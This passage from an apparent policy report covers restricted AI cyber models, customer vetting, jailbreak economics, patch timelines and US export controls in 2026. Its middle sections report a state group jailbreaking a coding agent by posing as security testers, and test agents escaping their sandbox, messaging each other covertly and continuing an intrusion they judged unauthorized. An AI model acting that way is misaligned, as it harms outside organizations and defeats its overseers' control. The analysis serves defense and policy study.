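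Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom denied the allegation, saying there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China", as Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports.

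Tom's Hardware reports that the company earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024, employed seven people there and still held an investment of about $17 million in a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom. Affiliates of the company's parent, SK Group, have much larger interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. One affiliate, the chipmaker SK hynix, received Mythos in the same expansion.

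None of these reports alleges that SK Telecom misused the model or shared it with anyone. The case is therefore evidence of a disagreement over whom to trust, not a leak. It also shows how hard it is to decide whether to trust large companies, since many of the suppliers whose software most needs checking do business in China. On June 17, days after the allegation, Anthropic signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry that named SK Telecom among its local partners.

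### The November 2025 espionage campaign

There is much better evidence that a state has used an American model by posing as a legitimate customer. In November 2025, five months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign run largely by its coding agent. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

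The operators built software that directed the model through the stages of an attack, and got it to comply by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including exploring networks, exploiting flaws and sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The operators attacked about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, but broke into only a small number of them.

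The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work. A stronger model might need less checking, since Epoch AI thought that fewer false alarms were probably part of Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws. The same group with the same software could then attack more targets or succeed more often.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which could report only a campaign it had caught. Its monitoring eventually detected the group, but only after the group had made sustained use of the model and some intrusions had succeeded.

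Anyone could buy access to the coding agent in 2025. Vetting would now make the same deception harder, because falsely claiming to be testing a network is no longer enough to get access to the strongest model. But a state can afford to set up a real security company, hire certified testers and run it for a year to build a track record. It could also recruit someone at a company that Anthropic has already approved.

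### The case for defense in depth

The public versions of these models depend on their safeguards, since vetting does not protect them. Anthropic does not claim that these safeguards are perfect. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues for defense in depth, in which several imperfect protections make up for each other's gaps. The company tries to ensure that any jailbreak either unlocks only one kind of answer or requires a lot of resources to develop. Monitoring should then catch the users who get through. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days partly to support this monitoring.

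Closing accounts that send harmful requests stops an attack only while the filter works well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the provider closes an account after blocking 20 harmful requests from it. If the filter misses 1% of such requests, an attacker gets on average about 0.2 harmful answers per account, so an attack that needs 50 answers would take about 250 accounts. If the attacker finds a universal jailbreak that gets 90% of harmful requests through, one account would yield about 180 answers before the provider closed it. Cheap accounts, including resold ones, also weaken this defense.

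Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to make accidental success less likely. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the filter will usually get help with something in the margin, such as a routine search for simple bugs, rather than with a full attack. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which is one reason so many defenders complained about refusals.

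Testing up to June was encouraging. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outside hacker claimed soon after the launch to have jailbroken the model with prompts alone, but Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was real. On June 30 Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. It had also trained a new filter that blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that prompted the government's June order. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

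If 10,000 users each spent one hour trying to get past the filter, they would match or exceed in a day the thousands of hours that experts spent testing it, though with much less skill. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It has released newer Fable models since June, so the test results do not show how well its current safeguards hold.

How much a jailbreak matters depends on what else an attacker can use. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Its main example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner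 detects the flaw.

A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have been very valuable to an attacker in June. By December it would have added much less, because anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model's safeguards therefore need to hold mainly until open-weight models catch up with it.

A narrow jailbreak can still do great damage in the meantime, even if it works only once, by revealing a critical new flaw in software that millions of people use. The draft scale allows for this by letting assessors raise a rating when a single output is dangerous enough.

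Monitoring has a weaker record than the filters. The Discord group kept its access for about two weeks, and the man in Addis Ababa used two companies' models for more than 1,000 sessions despite several flagged violations. Both cases came before Fable 5 or involved older models, so they do not refute Anthropic's current approach. But that approach depends on monitoring if attackers get past the filters, and little public evidence shows that providers can reliably stop a careful user in time.

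### Lasting copies

Distillation and theft are more serious than misuse of an account because closing the account does not undo them. A rival developer with approved access could distill Mythos by collecting thousands of its answers about building exploits and training its own model on them. But that many requests would be easier to notice than an occasional request for an exploit.

A government that stole a model's weights would have the whole model and could run it without being watched. No theft of a restricted cyber model's weights is publicly known, but outside researchers did get into some of Anthropic's internal systems in October. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to reach the company's sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic said that they had not reached source code or model weights.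 It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

The incident shows that an AI agent can quickly find a way into a leading developer's network, but not that it could take the weights. The researchers were not trying to do harm, and a developer should protect its weights far better than its job offers.

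A thief can keep a stolen model indefinitely, but its advantage is temporary. If open-weight models keep catching up in about five months, the thief gains at most that much time over someone who waits for an open-weight equivalent. For an intelligence service, though, those could be the months when the model is most valuable.

### Tests that escape

Vetting customers does not help when the developer loses control of a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's production systems. The models had been attempting ExploitGym with reduced safeguards and no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in software supporting the test environment and used it to reach the internet.

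OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives a fuller account. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Many copies of it were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and began sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some agents looked for the answers elsewhere and concluded that Hugging Face might have them.

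Most already had the code they needed to submit, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading system would also check how they had obtained it. They therefore continued the intrusion, which did not improve their score.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, in OpenAI's own systems. The break-in at Hugging Face began around July 10, and the company announced it on July 16. OpenAI's security team received its first alert only on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day.

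Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the models had "gone rogue", because people had switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. But OpenAI later reported that some agents reasoned that the intrusion was probably unauthorized and carried on after another agent told them to, while others refused to take part. The models' training was therefore partly at fault, but better isolation could have stopped the agents regardless of their reasoning.

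OpenAI found afterward that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat favorable to OpenAI, because the company had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors. Staff had also missed earlier warnings. One team had noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know the significance of that access.

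No adversary is known to have gained access to the models through this incident. But some agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where strangers could have found it. The agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A person with that control might have looked for the models' weights. OpenAI has since tightened access to the weights.

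Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost control of tests of its models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems. In each case, an outside partner had built the test and told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected the test to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July and did not find the fourth until August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe. Meta reported a similar incident.

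Independent testers can make the same mistake. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during an AISI evaluation in July. This is a problem for any policy of restriction because testers have to turn off safeguards to learn how dangerous a model is, so the model is least restrained while they are still finding out. Outside testing makes developers' claims more credible, but it also adds places where containment can fail.

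### Why a longer list is both safer and riskier

Every organization that gets a restricted model can fix flaws that others might miss, but it also gives intruders another way to reach the model. If each organization independently has a 1% chance of leaking access during a six-month lead, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 organizations and about 87% with 200, roughly Glasswing's size in June.

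The risk that adversaries gain access also grows with the number of authorized users, because any one of them could share a login, even at a company with excellent network security. Lindner estimated that thousands of employees at Glasswing's first 40 or so companies probably had access in April.

A single leak could end a government's exclusive use of a model for spying, but it does less harm to defense. Having 200 organizations fix their software may be worth the risk that one intruder uses the same model, especially if the provider soon cuts the intruder off. Ferren accepts this tradeoff. Denying a supplier access is also risky, because the flaws in its products will probably still be there when attackers have similar models.

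Providers can also give more organizations access without raising the risk of a leak in proportion. Anthropic's user limits and scanning service both help. If such measures cut each organization's chance of a leak from 1% to 0.25%, 200 organizations would carry about the same overall risk as 50 would without them.

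## Whether defenders turn early access into safer systems

Giving 200 organizations access to a restricted model is worth the added risk of a leak only if the flaws they find get fixed. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depended on how fast they could check, report and patch them. Its own figures support this, since by November open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to them.

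### From a finding to an installed fix

One flaw that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. The model also built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site could look genuine. wolfSSL has since fixed the flaw, but a device is no safer until its owner installs the fix, which can happen only after several slow steps.

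AI has sped up bug discovery the most. Several Glasswing members told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Someone then has to reproduce each finding to confirm it, and judge how serious it is. AI helps here too. The security team for PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red to trace reported flaws through its code and to spot reports that share a cause. But Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a person still decides every case. AI has also added to the work by making reports easy to write. The team spends as long ruling out a crash that nobody can reproduce as it does confirming a real bug.

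The finder then checks that no fix already exists and reports the flaw privately to the maintainers. By convention, finders publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they need more time to design patches.

A model can draft the patch, and many Glasswing members use Mythos Preview for this. The maintainers still have to make sure the change does not break programs that rely on the old behavior. Every manufacturer that uses a library such as wolfSSL must then build the new version into an update for its devices.

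Installing patches is the step that AI has changed least. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that companies often test patches first to avoid crashes, and that many fixes require downtime. SecurityWeek reports that even in well-run offices, Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of computers, and forced restarts come only on day 11. A hospital with one scanner has to update it when no patient needs it. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the scanner, there may be no update to install.

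### What Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

Glasswing's roughly 50 initial members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software by May 22. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws found in Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches.

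Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the members had fixed, so outsiders cannot calculate a repair rate for the software that Glasswing was mainly meant to protect. The figures for open-source software are better because Anthropic searched more than 1,000 projects itself and reports the results on a public dashboard. The table combines Anthropic's May update with the dashboard's figures for May and November. The May dashboard figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

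| Open-source flaws | By May 22 | By November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, all severities | 23,019 | No figure |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | No figure |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 | No figure |
| Of those checked, confirmed as real | 1,587 | No figure |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | No figure |
| Reported to maintainers, all severities | 1,596 | 5,087 |
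| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The 23,019 figure counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws that the model produced, before anyone checked them. People had examined fewer than a third of the candidates that the model rated high or critical in severity. Of those examined, about nine in ten were real, but people confirmed the high or critical rating for only about six in ten.

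Maintainers fixed a somewhat higher share of serious flaws than of the rest. Of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, maintainers had fixed 75, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity, which means much of the delay came before any maintainer had seen the problem.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Most reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do the work were already overloaded. By November the 90-day period had ended for every flaw reported by May. Between May and November, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more fixes, so the number of flaws without a known fix tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Fasano and colleagues judged that the head start was over by then.

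Anthropic also says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, which is hard to reconcile with a repair rate of 14%. The average probably covers only flaws that maintainers have already patched, which leaves out the slow cases.

Nearly all of these numbers come from Anthropic, although six outside security firms did most of the checking. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) welcomed the discoveries but objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company was asking people to trust data it would not release. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that the dashboard listed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had said 88 had public advisories. The gap may partly reflect Anthropic's policy of withholding details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, but outsiders could still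 check less than a third of the claimed advisories.

Companies fix flaws faster when they own the code. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed to customers fixing their own code instead of going through volunteer maintainers. The customers were using Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. For these companies, a quick repair process mattered more than access to a restricted model.

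### How a public fix can help attackers

Anthropic tested how much a model speeds up turning a published fix into an exploit. Given 18 recent Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits by itself. It also built eight from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, even though Microsoft does not publish the source code. It finished those eight within 18 hours, before a typical office computer would have received the update.

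Anthropic cautions that a real campaign would require further work. But criminals are also moving quickly. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes attacks on two programming tools, Langflow and Marimo, that began about 20 and 10 hours, respectively, after their flaws became public.

On October 29, Epoch AI published a similar experiment with the open-weight model GLM-5.3, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Because Firefox is open source, Mozilla's fixes appear in its public code before users receive them in an update, and the experiment exploited this delay. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. It produced a web page that could read files on the computer of any Firefox user who opened it, without another click. This worked against all six versions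 released between September 17 and October 26 and cost about $1,000 per version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The $1,000 is the cost of running an attack once everything is in place. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing, although they designed the set-up to resemble what an unsophisticated hacker could use. Published fixes alone were not enough for the attacks on the most recent versions, which also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed despite similar spending, but the researchers don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, which the researchers had described to the model as a security exercise.

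The result means that defenders can lose their head start on a flaw as soon as they publish the fix. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw that GLM-5.3 could never have found. Once the fix appears in public code, someone with GLM-5.3 may be able to work out the flaw from it, however far behind the open-weight model is in general. If defenders publish fixes faster than users install them, they may increase the danger in the short run.

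Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, move fixes more quickly from test versions to the main release, and avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. In open-source projects, keeping a fix private means fewer people can check it for mistakes. Privacy may also protect less over time, since models are getting better at reading programs without their source code. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but an attacker who can build an exploit in less than two days still has several days to use it.

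Basic measures such as multi-factor login and detailed logs, which Anthropic also recommends, would limit the damage from some attacks that come before the update.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP's maintainers had known about part of the problem for two years. In 2024 an outside firm did PHP's first security audit in years, and a developer fixing one of its findings noticed a further fault in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody could find a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many add-ons maintained by others. The security team needed consensus and could not reach it, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

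The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that funds PHP's development, had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026. It then joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program under which the security firm Calif began an audit on July 30. On August 11, Calif reported that an attacker could use an old fault in PHP to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on August 24. The foundation credits these reports, rather than the Mythos scan, with revealing how serious the fault was. The Next Web reported that the researchers' audits had used OpenAI and Google models.

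The repair became the foundation's top priority, and staff eventually worked on it around the clock, including weekends. They also fixed a second critical flaw. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the largest web hosts were to receive the fixes privately before the public did. This was also a form of differential access, though to a patch rather than a model.

The flaws became public on October 20, when their catalog numbers began circulating online two days before the planned release of the fixes. People were soon advising website owners to shut their sites down until a patch arrived. PHP released the fixes the next day. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that the developer who published the changes had slept for four hours, and that governments across Europe were taking servers offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which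 runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. Volunteers suggested stopgaps, but a PHP developer quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) warned that only an update would solve the problem.

At least one attacker tried to exploit the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt on October 17, four days before the patch. Whittaker thinks the attacker either stole the details or found the flaws independently.

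Accounts of what followed differ. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) reported "mass activity" soon after the release, a term that can include scans and failed attempts. SC Media UK reported on October 26 that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but that mass exploitation had not appeared. On October 30, Whittaker wrote that the private distribution of fixes had mostly worked and that a wave of hacked websites had been "largely averted", though millions of sites and servers remained unpatched. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) appeared on November 4 under a headline that said an exploit "ravages servers". In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

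The alarm may have been justified even though no disaster followed. The flaws were hard to exploit, which gave defenders some time, but *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) reports that one researcher broke into an unpatched test server in about 19 hours and then published working code. Temporary closures and quick updates may also have prevented many of the feared break-ins. How much of the reaction was necessary depends on how many sites would otherwise have been broken into, which is unknown.

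The October release did not fully fix the problem either. Someone disclosed a related flaw two days later, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported on November 19 that a fix was only then about to arrive. That day's release patched seven critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) notes that one of them existed because the October fix was incomplete.

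Early access helped the PHP team settle on a repair. For two years the fault had been a theoretical worry, and the team could not agree on how to fix it. After Calif showed that attackers could use it, the team produced a fix in 71 days. Most of that time went to design, testing and coordination, which no access program could remove. GLM-5.3 became available to everyone during that period.

### Organizations at the trailing edge

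Deniz's company updated more than 300 websites within 24 hours of the PHP release because it already had a list of its servers and a way to update them automatically. InfoQ describes other operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. Deniz promotes the tool that made the company's updates, but the contrast is plausible. The PHP project no longer supported version 8.1 or older. It published source code changes for three of those versions, but these help only people who can build the software themselves.

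Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for companies that depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. These can be reasonable ways to save money as long as attackers consider the company too small to bother with. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes that protection by making it worthwhile to attack more targets, more often.

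If a hypothetical clinic would pay a $50,000 ransom and an attack has a 2% chance of success, the attempt is worth $1,000 on average to a criminal. An attack that takes $5,000 of skilled labor would lose money, but one that costs $100 would be profitable. Cheaper attacks can therefore make the clinic a target even if its defenses don't change.

Murphy and Stone also expect exploits to arrive sooner after a flaw becomes known. Even today's best defenders will then need to patch faster, so such companies will have to do more than match those defenders' current speed. Moving to software that the supplier runs and updates would help, where such a service exists and the company can afford it.

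Government agencies that support these organizations can fall behind too. CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, did not get full access to Mythos Preview until about June 10, nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports that the agency still lacked clear guidance from the White House. A water utility that relied on CISA for help had no equivalent to the weeks that a bank on the Glasswing list could spend searching its own systems with the model.

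Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, attributes such slowness to authorization, procurement and audits, which bind only defenders. Ondrejka's company sells software to military commands and would benefit from looser rules, but Hugging Face's experience supports the argument. When safeguards blocked its staff in July, they used an open-weight model instead, which helped them reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

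### Paying for maintenance

The case for funding open-source maintainers is that a fix to PHP, for example, can protect millions of websites whose owners have never contributed to the project. Each owner has little reason to pay, since the fix will be free anyway. Whittaker reports that bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies do not pay their share.

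Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team of volunteers and contractors published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. That is about seven such reports for every published flaw, and the team still had a backlog. Programs that pay for more searching add to this work unless they also pay for people to sort the reports and fix the flaws.

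Anthropic's initial commitments mostly supported the search for flaws. It offered usage credits worth up to 25 times its donations to open-source organizations, though the true ratio is lower because credits cost the company less than their list price. It has since begun working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers handle reports. In June Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches.

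PHP's foundation blames the two-year delay on both a lack of resources and a process that let disagreement block any repair, so money alone would not have solved everything. The team has started allowing majority decisions. But the foundation also says it could not have put several people on the problem full time in August without its existing funding. With fewer paid staff, the patch might not have been ready when the news leaked.

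### Plausible values for f and T

These results help fill in the earlier exposure formula, in which f is the share of exploitable flaws that defenders find during their lead and T is the average time from discovery to an installed fix. The evidence is better for T than for f, and it suggests that T varies enormously across kinds of software.

For a browser with weekly releases and automatic updates, T is probably about a month or less. PHP took 71 days just to release its fix, so an average of four months is a reasonable guess for users who do update. For volunteer-run projects, the dashboard data give a rough minimum. Even if all 629 known fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, maintainers had fixed only 39% of those flaws more than five months later. At a steady rate, that implies an average of at least 11 months to fix a flaw, not counting the time users take to install the fix. If Anthropic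 has missed as many fixes as it has counted, the minimum falls to between three and four months. For equipment that nobody can patch, T is effectively infinite.

There is no good estimate of f because the published totals leave out the flaws that defenders missed. It is clearly below 1 even for software that gets a lot of attention. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox in the autumn used an unpublished flaw despite Mozilla's repairs in the spring, although developers may have introduced the flaw after those repairs. The PHP reports are more encouraging. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found the same underlying fault within two weeks, which suggests that people with similar tools tend to find the same flaws.

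Researchers could measure f more directly by giving an open-weight model a version of a program from before the defenders' search and seeing which exploitable flaws it finds. If it found 20 and the defenders had already found 15 of them, f would be about 0.75 for attackers using that model.

The table shows the remaining exposure after a five-month lead for a low and a high value of f. Open-weight releases suggest a lead of about that length.

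| Kind of software | Assumed T | Exposure if f = 0.4 | Exposure if f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with automatic updates | 1 month | 60% | 21% |
| PHP, for users who update | 4 months | 71% | 43% |
| Volunteer-run open-source project | 12 months | 86% | 73% |
| Equipment that nobody can patch | Never | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the share of flaws found cuts a browser's exposure by 39 percentage points but a volunteer project's by only 13. A better model is therefore most useful to organizations that already repair their software quickly, the kind that Glasswing admitted first. The others would have to repair flaws faster before a stronger search tool could make much difference.

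## Government control of access in the United States since June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided which organizations could first use Mythos Preview to search their own software. Since June the US government has taken part in such decisions. It first invited developers to cooperate. Ten days later it used export-control law against Anthropic, which then shut off its two strongest models for all users worldwide.

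### The June 2 executive order

President Donald Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 with technology executives present, but he canceled the event because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to PBS. The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a new model. The version Trump signed privately on June 2 cut this to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

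Under the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer can ask whether the government considers a model still in development a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability and consulting other officials. For a covered model, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

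Every step is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not have created a licensing system without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress.

The 30 days could shorten other defenders' head start. With a five-month lead and six-month repairs, the remaining exposure is 55% under the earlier formula if defenders find 80% of the flaws. If only the government has the model for the first month, the other defenders' lead falls to four months and the exposure rises to 61%. Government testers could offset this increase by reporting the flaws they find that month, but the NSA, which helps run the review, has reasons to keep some flaws secret.

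The order does create a channel for such reports. It tells the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the findings and decide which patches are most urgent. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The companies' own programs had mostly left out such organizations. The only money the order mentions is what existing grant programs can spare, and it is for better ways of detecting flaws, although repairing them takes longer.

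### The June 5 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days later, directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI models quickly and from several suppliers. They must also make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

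This requirement is hard to meet with a hosted model. Anthropic can keep Mythos from criminals because it can cut off any user, but the memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no supplier can cut them off. An agency could settle for a contractual promise or ask for its own copy of the model on machines it controls, but that copy would also need protection from theft. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, called the memorandum a "study in conflicting impulses". Officials want as much commercial AI as possible, but they fear the limits that suppliers may build into it.

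### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed the company by letter that it needed a license to give either model to any foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

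Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to stop serving Americans.

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 on June 26 for organizations listed in an attachment to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The government was now controlling access by organization instead of nationality. Because Anthropic restored the model only to approved organizations, Americans working elsewhere could not use it either. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

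OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company said that the government had asked for this "short-term step" and that wider release should follow within weeks. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was asked rather than ordered, but it had just seen what the government could do to a developer. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration. On June 26, *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued that the supposedly voluntary order now worked as compulsory preapproval.

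Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

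Anthropic said that under the arrangement it would give government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with computing power and staff help. It would also tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and take part in the new clearinghouse. Anthropic had been working with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the June 2 order, so it might have accepted much of this without the letter, but the letter added a threat that the department can carry out again.

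Fable 5 returned on July 1. A headline in Fortune called the outcome "a fragile truce" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau often publishes a draft of a new control and invites comments, as it did for intrusion software in 2015. It can skip that process by sending a single company an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on that company.

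The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). In June, the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model for the first time.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. The law firm Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide requirement.

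The letter also relied on the idea of a deemed export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States legally exports it to that person's home country. Suppose a Canadian citizen without permanent US residency works at Anthropic in San Francisco. If the weights are controlled, giving them to this employee probably counts as exporting them to Canada. It is much less clear that Anthropic exports anything when a lawyer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer, because the weights never leave the provider's servers and the lawyer sees neither them nor the source code.

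The government could argue that the controlled export is one of three things.

| Possible export | Whom a control would reach | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as working exploits | Foreign users who obtain them | The letter named the models, not a kind of answer |
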